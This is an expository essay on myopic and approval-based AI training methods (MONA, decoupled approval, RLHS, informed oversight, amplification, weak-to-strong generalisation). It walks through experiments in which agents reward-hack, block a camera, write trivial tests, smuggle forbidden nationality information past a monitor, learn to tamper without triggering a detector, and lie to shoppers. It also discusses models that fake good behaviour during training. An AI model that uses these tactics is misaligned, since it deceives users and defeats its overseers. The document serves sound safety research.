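One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in.

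Suppose the intended behaviour takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended behaviour earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so an ordinary agent learns to block the camera. A MONA agent gets −0.01 for pushing a box towards the camera, the same as for any other move that doesn't score. If the overseer expects the agent to put one box in the hole, she considers the push a detour. If the detour adds four steps, her approval falls by 0.04, and nothing that happens later offsets this.

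Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, compared reward tampering to an investment, because the agent puts in effort now to collect high rewards later. An agent that gets credit only for the current step has no reason to invest unless the overseer approves of the investment itself.

*MONA* proves this as a theorem, using a causal graph of the agent's situation. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward it is optimising. An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state and the two parts of the present reward. This means the MONA agent has no incentive to set up a later hack, but it still has one to influence r_A, for example by making a bad action look good to the person rating it.

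The overseer must not base r_A on what the action actually led to. She can put as much effort as she likes into forecasting its results, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. According to Oesterheld's results, rating actions without seeing any outcome also makes the agent follow the overseer's decision theory. The agent keeps its own world model for predicting ratings and for planning within a single step.

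### Two experiments with language models

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions.

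The experiment used 649 problems for training and a separate 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did worse on good tests it had not written. Both agents had tried the hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it. The researchers think the length penalty made the hack more attractive, because returning the input takes fewer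 characters than sorting it.

In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, omitting the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor, also a Gemini model, penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and always matched their nationality. The agent received 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

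Across five seeds, MONA agents reached roughly that limit and ordinary agents exceeded it. The monitor barely penalized either. The ordinary agents had learned to get information about nationality past the monitor and use it in their decisions. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents then did much worse, while the MONA agents' performance stayed the same.

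The monitor seems to have had little effect on this behaviour. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality openly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can lead an agent to use forbidden information covertly, but not that pressure from a monitor caused it to hide this.

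The researchers also built an auction environment, but the agents never settled into the expected hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more highly in half of them. The researchers expected agents trained across the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices. These agents tried several ways of coordinating but eventually bid up to their limits, as did agents trained on one auction at a time. The researchers suspected problems with the training set-up and left the experiment out of their main results.

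### Longer horizons and poorer forecasts

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could vary the quality of the forecasts and the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that training credits to an action. They calculated r_A from the value function of a policy that always puts exactly one box in the hole. With these perfect forecasts, an agent with a one-step horizon learned the intended behaviour, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

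They then added random noise to the forecasts. The one-step agent failed at the task more often, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to perform well and short enough to avoid the hack. When the researchers removed the approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval.

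The safe horizon depends on the length of the hack. In a variant with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the hack appeared. In a real task nobody knows how long the shortest hack is, so the designer has to choose a conservative horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always lead to a higher return. *MONA* gives an example in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would have this effect. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. The first steps of a long hack may likewise happen to score well for some other reason, so *MONA* can't prove that a short horizon rules out such hacks. It considers these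 accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

A short horizon might also prevent a hack just by making the agent less likely to discover it. To test this, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. They used PPO, a common algorithm for training neural networks by trial and error. The agent lost the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch, so MONA's effect doesn't depend on the agent never finding the hack.

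### Approval based on outcomes

Basing approval on results instead of a forecast brought the hacking back in the loan task. The researchers replaced the rating of the summary with a trial. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of Gemini, let it accept or reject the applicant, and used the score for that decision as the approval. Nationality affected the decisions again, even though the agent still optimised only one step at a time. Although the agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, it could learn what would influence the fixed copy.

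Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem without any trial. If the overseer sets up a prediction market on the loan summaries, traders may notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and predict a high score. The overseer then approves of the summary without knowing why they predicted it. If she finishes the task herself in a simulator, she blocks any hack that she would be very unlikely to complete, but the agent can gain by nudging her towards a hack. At the extreme, she lets the agent finish the real task and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

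*MONA* suggests that it will often be best for the overseer to estimate how useful an action is without seeing what the agent does next. She then only needs to understand why the action helps, and doesn't have to carry out the plan herself.

### Move 37 and the cost of foresight

MONA can also prevent agents from learning good plans that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated that move in advance would probably have rated it low, and *MONA* acknowledges that its method would make such a move difficult or impossible for an agent to learn.

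In Go, limiting planning to what the overseer can foresee would weaken play and bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose r_A is the value an expert could expect if she took over after the agent's action. Adding the immediate reward gives Q(s, a) for the expert's policy, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that does this in every state earns at least as much on average as the expert.

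For example, a chess expert may choose a quiet move that gives her a 50% chance of winning because she hasn't considered another quiet move that would give her a 60% chance. A program that imitates her plays the first move. A MONA agent plays the second if she judges the resulting position correctly, and it may improve on her choice again at the next move. But suppose a queen sacrifice leads to a position from which she would win only 5% of the time, because she would miss the follow-up. The agent won't play it, even if a perfect player would win from there every time.

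If the approval reflected perfect play instead, the agent would find the best policy, including the sacrifice. Both results assume that the approval is exact, but the expert may misjudge even her own chances.

*MONA* did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and the researchers thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. The researchers advised more monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and the developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. The researchers expected MONA to matter more once systems became too capable for people to detect or correct their hacks reliably.

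### A learned overseer in the camera task

The perfect forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already knew how to solve the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, replaced them with learned forecasts. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of behaviour. One predicted how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

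| Agent | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. Heath checked those figures but did not retrain the agents. He reran the version of the experiment that calculates the best policy exactly instead of using a neural network.

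The agent with the learned overseer hacked in no episode, but it did nothing useful in about 88% of them. Its average return on the intended task was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 for wandering for all 50 steps. An agent that can hardly push a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so we can't infer much about the learned overseer from the absence of hacking. Heath suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

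His training runs were also very short. The best one lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most configurations with only one random seed. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the hack. Heath did not repeat the experiments with language models, where an overseer has to forecast how useful a piece of text will be rather than where a box will end up.

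### Rating one action while taking another

An earlier method, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), deals with tampering that benefits the agent immediately. In the paper's setting, the agent can change the overseer's feedback before it arrives. Let δ(s, a) be the overseer's real approval of action a in state s. The agent observes δ(s, a) + c, where c is an error that depends on the state the agent has brought about.

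Suppose the overseer gives a rating of 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to whatever rating appears on the agent's display. The display then shows 1 when the agent works and 10 when it presses the button. Even an agent that optimises one step at a time learns to press the button, because the gain arrives in the same step.

Uesato and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training changes only the probability of the action she rated. If the agent presses the button with probability p, the displayed rating averages 1 + 10p when she was asked about working and 10p when she was asked about pressing the button. The average rating for working is therefore higher by 1 for any p.

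The general argument takes one line. Let k be the action the overseer rates, and let ∇log π(k | s) be the change in the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent drew the two actions independently. Its second factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The tampering therefore cancels out on average, even if the overseer never notices it.

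Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They trained a network on the true rewards to provide the approval. Most results are averages over two seeds.

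| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from optimising one step at a time. The agents in the third row moved a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but they did not make detours to find one. Drawing the rated action separately reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, the same change reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

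The second row shows the risk of training against a detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but agents trained against it learned to tamper without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Christiano's example of manipulating Hugh breaks this assumption, because manipulating him raises his rating of manipulation and lowers his rating of doing nothing. With these ratings, training discourages manipulation only while the agent chooses it less than about 44% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still avoid tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions.

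Decoupling also makes the overseer's work harder, because she has to rate actions whose results never occur. MONA's overseer has a similar task, since she is not allowed to use the results even when she could see them.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, before either of these papers, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that the drawbacks of myopic training outweigh its benefits. His discussion with Rohin Shah (who later co-wrote *MONA*) and others covers most of the disagreement about such methods.

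Ngo's first argument is that approval and reward are interchangeable. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define a reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An ordinary agent that adds up this reward ends up with M as its optimal Q function, so it behaves just like a myopic agent that maximises M. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, approval of 0.9 for moving down from the middle and 0.729 for moving up gives rewards of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 and 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0. This recovers the original reward for both moves.

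Shah agreed that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward, but the ordinary agent would then have to redo planning that the ratings already contained. He was more concerned with imperfect feedback. He thought a small error in approval probably wouldn't encourage a catastrophe, but a small error in a reward could, because many simple rewards make it useful to gain power first. He gave the example of a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting points, which a person rating each move would not have approved of.

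Shah conceded that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have stopped the boat too, but he thought people are better at giving approval than rewards. Another participant added that every policy is optimal for some reward, even acting at random. The existence of an equivalent reward therefore doesn't make a method dangerous. Whether it is dangerous depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval.

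Ngo expected an overseer to decide what to approve of by predicting outcomes and judging how good they are. If more power would help the agent reach good outcomes, she would approve of gaining power, just as an ordinary agent would learn to value it. Alex Turner doubted this. He argued that an AI that maximised a reward for Turner having a fun day might do something terrible to secure it, but that if he approved or disapproved of each action separately, many of his judgements would have to go wrong in the same direction to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't really separate, because each applies the same test of whether the action will lead to a fun day.

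His second argument is about usefulness. If an agent sends an email, a trainer using ordinary rewards can give it 0 and wait for the reply, and training will credit the later reward to the email. A myopic trainer has to know at once whether the email was a good idea. Shah replied that somebody has to make long-term predictions in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback. He hoped AI assistance could make the overseer more capable than the agent. He also suggested the overseer could let the agent finish and review all its actions before rating each step.

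Ngo pointed out that this suggestion would give up the main safety benefit. If a series of actions manipulates the overseer into thinking the final state is wonderful, and she looks at that state before rating the actions, she will approve of all of them. The later loan experiment supports Ngo's point. MONA avoids this problem by forbidding the overseer to use results, but it then has the full drawback Ngo described.

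Ngo also thought that tampering would be too difficult for an agent to do by accident, so an agent that tampered would do so on purpose, and myopic training would not stop it from forming that purpose. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the apple collectors tampered only because blocks happened to lie in their way, and ordinary training then reinforced the tampering. His argument applies better to tampering that takes a long series of precise steps, which an agent is unlikely to find by chance.

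### Training incentives and planning inside the model

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. A model may have to plan ahead to predict far-sighted ratings, as an agent does when it predicts Hugh's ratings of chess moves. Scoring each step can also produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Language models, for example, learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training scores them on one word at a time.

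MONA's theorem is about what the training objective rewards, and a trained model may not pursue that objective. Suppose three models all take the action with the highest approval, 0.9, at every step of training. One predicts ratings. Another has adopted the overseer's long-term goal and plans for it. The third has a different long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change it. All three get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. If the third model sometimes took an action with an approval of 0.8 to advance its own goal, training would discourage that action, but the goal could survive if the model learned to wait before acting on it.

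*MONA* similarly concedes that although its method removes an incentive for multi-step hacks, a model that has acquired a stable character from other training may still pursue them. The experiments tested the agents' behavior in their training environments, so the results can't distinguish the three models.

*Scheming AIs*, a report by Joe Carlsmith, discusses models that fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Carlsmith thinks that training for long-term goals makes such models more likely, and he includes training on short episodes if it is meant to produce long-term optimisation. That description seems to fit MONA, whose ratings favour actions that help later.

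Evan Hubinger, another participant in the 2020 discussion, cared more about myopic thinking than about myopic training, because a model that thought myopically would have no long-term goal to hide. He hoped to get such a model by training it to imitate its overseer's answers rather than to seek her approval. Ngo asked why the model would think about imitation rather than adopt the overseer's goal, since both would usually produce the same answers. Abram Demski suggested judging a training method by whether small errors in its scores can lead to large errors in outcomes. A designer could apply that test without knowing how the model thinks, but it would cover only the behaviour that the scores encourage.

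## Giving the overseer what the agent knows

An agent trained as *MONA* proposes can learn only plans whose value its overseer can foresee, so it becomes more useful when she can foresee more. In Christiano's view, she needs to know only what the agent knows.

If the overseer in the two-box example has the agent's evidence that the diamond is 70% likely to be in box A, the overseer rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and the agent takes A. Over many such pairs of boxes, the agent finds the diamond 70% of the time, as often as a utility learner with the same evidence would.

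### Evidence the overseer cannot read

Now give the agent a scanner that picks the right box 90% of the time and produces readings the overseer can't interpret. The scanner points to box B. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability for B rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

The overseer still rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, so an agent that predicts her ratings chooses A, even though it believes there is only a 21% chance that the diamond is there. Over many pairs of boxes, an agent that followed the scanner would succeed 90% of the time, but one that follows her ratings succeeds only 70% of the time. If she rated the choice after opening the box, the agent would follow the scanner. But rating by results brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to remove.

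Researchers call this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which it disappears: the overseer's rating must be an efficient estimate of the true utility U relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent must be unable to predict her mistakes. For every action y it could take,

E_A[rating(y)] = E_A[U(y)].

When the condition holds, an agent that maximises the rating also maximises U, as far as it can tell. The condition fails with the scanner, because the agent expects box B to have a rating of 0.3 but a utility of 0.79.

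An overseer can be much more intelligent than the agent and still fail to meet the condition. A teacher may know far more than a pupil without knowing which book the pupil copied an essay from. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* mentions a mathematical version, in which the overseer wants a truly random string. The agent can instead apply a function O to an input that starts with 111 and continues at random. The agent knows how it made the string, but the overseer can't find out if O is hard to run backwards. She could require the agent to generate its output in a provably random way, but that doesn't seem to work for very different problems.

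Lang and Forré list several experiments in which an overseer's ignorance of this kind caused training to produce unwanted behavior. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. Models have also misled human evaluators who had too little time or expertise to check answers and programs.

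Lang and Forré distinguish between an evaluator who doesn't see everything that happened and one who sees all of it but can't work out what matters. For example, someone may read every line of an attempted proof and still not know whether it is correct. Giving the evaluator the agent's observations solves only the first problem.

### Explaining an action before the rating

In the planting example, the agent can easily give the overseer the evidence she lacks. She puts the chance of frost at 50%, and the agent puts it at 20%. Before she rates anything, the agent shows her the weather records, and she lowers her estimate to 30%. Planting early is now worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to her and planting late is still worth 60, so the agent plants early.

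She hasn't adopted the agent's estimate and doesn't need to, since any estimate below 40% leads to the same choice. To lower her estimate from 50% to 40%, the records only had to be 1.5 times as likely before a mild spring as before a frosty one. By the agent's own estimate, the explanation saves all 20 points that planting late would have lost.

The agent also had a reason to explain, because explaining raised its best possible rating from 60 to 70. It has no such reason when the truth would lower its rating. Christiano suggested training an agent to choose both an action and an explanation, and scoring it on the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this works poorly when a good explanation lowers the overseer's evaluation of the action.

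Some invented numbers show how stubborn the trouble can be. One plan has a hidden flaw that the agent can explain fully. The other is sound, but the agent can put only 30% of its reasons into words. Let w be the bonus for a fully informative explanation:

| Plan and explanation | Overseer's evaluation | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan, no explanation | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Flawed plan, full explanation | 0.2 | w | 0.2 + w |
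| Sound plan, partial explanation | 0.6 | 0.3w | 0.6 + 0.3w |

The agent chooses the flawed plan however large the bonus w is. It keeps quiet about the flaw if w is below 0.7 and explains it perfectly if w is above 0.7. If it could explain both plans equally well, any bonus above 0.3 would be enough to make it choose the sound one. The method therefore depends on good actions being about as easy to explain as bad ones.

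Overseers may not be able to understand an agent's reasons even when it explains them. Christiano has described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. He thinks this is a problem only because of competitive pressure, since people could otherwise accept that loss.

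*informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, so that her rating can draw on everything the agent used. This requires her to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised, and the entry describes a solution that assumes little about this as preferable. Reasoning written in plain English doesn't guarantee that she sees everything either, since the loan summaries conveyed nationality without a monitor detecting it.

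*MONA* allows the agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it. This doesn't weaken the method's protection against multi-step hacks, but it can make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent may get a high rating for a bad action by explaining it persuasively.

### Copies of the model as assistants

If the evidence is too long or too technical for the overseer, she can have help reading it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes approval-based amplification, in which a model is trained to maximise the approval of a human who has the model's help. The improved model then assists her in the next round. The model can also stand in for the human in some fraction of cases.

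With such help, the grower wouldn't have to read forty years of weather records. She could ask one copy of the model how often frost came in this week of the year, ask another to look for years the first had left out, and check a few entries herself. Each question is small enough for her to judge the answer. A related method rewards each of two copies for pointing out flaws in the other's work, including mistakes the other has hidden. People may still make systematic errors on the small questions, and help with the large ones doesn't correct those errors.

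The hope is that the assisted overseer ends up knowing everything the agent knows about an action. If she does, her ratings are a safe guide. Suppose the agent takes action 1 rather than action 2 because it expects a higher rating. Then she must believe that action 1 is better. Her judgement already takes in everything the agent knows, and we trust it above our own, so we have no grounds for disagreeing. The difficulty lies entirely in the assumption that she knows as much as the agent.

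Hubinger compares the scheme with imitative amplification, in which M learns to give the answers that Amp(M) would give. Repeated without limit, imitation leads to a huge tree of humans consulting one another. Approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of a human who is consulting an earlier model. Any of these models might game its approval signal, so Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that the tree as a whole does what people want.

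Someone might still choose to train on approval because people often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced, so the model may offer considerations no human would have thought of. The model may also learn more from each rating than from a comparison with a human answer. But it may equally learn to produce convincing ideas that are worthless. People will notice if these ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, the method will look better than it is until then.

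The incentive to win approval also affects the help the model gives its overseer. If the model gains by fooling the human, it may hide facts from her or make its internal workings harder to inspect. Hubinger's proposal therefore adds a second training signal, which penalises M according to how likely Amp(M) thinks M is to cause a catastrophe, but that judgement comes from the same overseer. He allows that training a model to be useful to the human could instead make her a better overseer.

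In one variant, the human decides what she would have done before she sees M's answer, and her approval measures how close the answer comes to that. This removes most of the opportunities for gaming, and the limit is again the tree of humans. However, it gives up the answers she could have recognised as good but would not have thought of, which were the main reason to use approval.

### How much foresight each kind of approval admits

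*MONA* puts the ways of constructing approval in rough order, from the safest to the least safe. The order depends mainly on how far the approval reflects what the agent would actually achieve:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Foresight the agent can use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task herself | Plans she could carry out | Rejects much that would work |
| Estimates how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Plans she can understand but not carry out | Misjudges a single step |
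| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team | Plans the predictor can understand | The predictor foresees a high score and misses or ignores a hack |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulator | Steps that prove useful once she acts on them | The agent nudges her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Nearly all of the agent's own planning | Any hack that works in the simulator |
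| Lets the agent finish in the real world | All of the agent's own planning | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the first two rows of the list, an overseer who believes there is a 50% chance of frost has the agent plant late. In the third, she can commission a forecaster, and a forecast of 30% is low enough for the agent to plant early, but she then has to consider whether the forecaster shares her goals. In the fifth, early planting averages 80 if the simulator produces frost 20% of the time, but 100 if its designers forgot frost, in which case the agent plants early however likely frost really is.

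A simulator's gaps can also protect people from some hacks, because the agent has no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out. According to *MONA*, however, this option loses most of the method's benefit.

Explanations and assistants apply to the first three rows, where they improve the overseer's forecast without showing her what happened. In the lower rows, a result replaces her forecast, so the agent's foresight affects the rating whether or not she understands it.

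### Simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for showing evaluators simulated consequences. Their concern is a chatbot that gives advice. A customer usually rates it at the end of the conversation, when she can only predict how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

foresight: Σ P_H(o | what the chatbot told her) × U_H(o)

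hindsight: Σ P_W(o | what she then did) × U_H(o),

where P_W comes from a separate world model that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none is on offer. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that a television is 8K and she is 95% sure that it is telling the truth, she values her purchase at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If it is honest, she buys nothing and gets 0. She therefore rates the lie higher if she gives her rating on the spot. If a simulation first shows her what she bought, she rates the lie at −1, which is lower than the 0 for honesty.

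The world model may be wrong about the product, but the chatbot can't make it wrong by talking to the customer, so Liang and colleagues expect even an imperfect simulation to remove the incentive to deceive. The method also makes the decision depend on a world model again. If the model's own beliefs supply P_W, the hindsight rating combines the model's probabilities with the person's utilities, as a utility learner does.

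Liang and colleagues tested this with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing courses. In each conversation, the chatbot, but not the customer, could see a table with the price and eight features of three options, with some entries marked as unspecified. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 500 when the cheapest suitable option cost 400 scored 0.8.

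With immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell, until in the shopping task it was below the 0 for buying nothing. With hindsight, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios, half with each version of a Llama-3-8B chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs:

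| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, but their early ratings were significantly correlated with the true value of the decision only for the chatbot trained with hindsight. The difference carried over to other subjects, although the training had covered only shopping. On the hallucination questions in a general test of truthfulness, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

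Another language model, rather than people, supplied the training ratings, although Liang and colleagues separately studied how well human and AI feedback agree. The shopping task also suits the method unusually well, because the outcome depends on a few facts and appears as soon as the customer buys. Liang and colleagues note that longer chains of cause and effect would need simulations that adapt to the situation.

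*MONA* discusses this work and recommends the opposite for future systems more capable than people, which is to base ratings on foresight and use other methods to deal with one-step deception. Its loan experiment supports this recommendation, since hacking came back when approval depended on a simulated decision. The shopper in the earlier experiment forecast the result badly but judged it well, so showing it to her helped. In the loan task, the score for the result was biased by nationality, so relying on the result brought the bias in. Whether an overseer should see simulated consequences therefore depends on whether she judges plans or results better, and with a very capable agent she may judge both badly.

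### What a model believes after training on ratings

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told customers that two televisions had 8K resolution, although the table it had been given showed that neither did. A utility learner with that table and the customer's utilities would have had no reason to make the claim. Something in the training had led the chatbot to contradict information it could read.

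This behaviour doesn't show whether the chatbot still represented the facts correctly. It may have known that the claim was false, or training may have damaged its ability to read the table. If it still knows the facts, it only needs a reason to report them; otherwise, it has to relearn what it lost.

Several of the same researchers took up this question later in 2025 in *Machine Bullshit*. They compared a model's statements to the user with the probability it assigned to the same fact in a separate multiple-choice question. Their index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the two, so it is 0 when statements follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. Training on human-style feedback raised the index. If training had only confused the model, the same errors should have appeared in both its statements and its multiple-choice answers. But the model also learned to produce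 its multiple-choice answers, so they are only indirect evidence of what it believes.

On this evidence, an agent can have a world model that no longer determines what it tells people. The model may still help it get high ratings, for instance by showing which false claims the customer can't check. That makes accurate beliefs more dangerous in a system trained on uninformed ratings than they would be if the system ignored them. The hindsight chatbots had the same table and started from the same models, and they used the table honestly when honesty earned the better rating. Liang and colleagues trained them separately, so the experiment leaves open whether better ratings could make a chatbot honest after it had learned to deceive.

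### Strong models with weak supervisors

An agent might act on what it knows even if nobody manages to inform the overseer, provided it learns from her ratings what she was trying to reward. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on this, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small language model played the part of the human. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Their measure was

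performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed, raised this to nearly 80% when the two models were furthest apart. But when the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer, which is the closest of these tasks to learning approval, simple training recovered only about 10%.

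A student that predicted its supervisor's labels perfectly would do no better than its supervisor, because it would reproduce every mistake. An approval-directed agent is meant to predict its overseer's ratings, so the better it predicts a mistaken overseer, the less its own knowledge affects what it does. The gains in these experiments came from students that failed to copy their supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, since language models learn from text that people wrote.

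Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that the gains depend heavily on the supervisor and the student knowing different things. They also found that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. This is a problem for an overseer who relies on copies of the agent, because a copy can pass on what the agent knows but is likely to miss the same things the agent misses.
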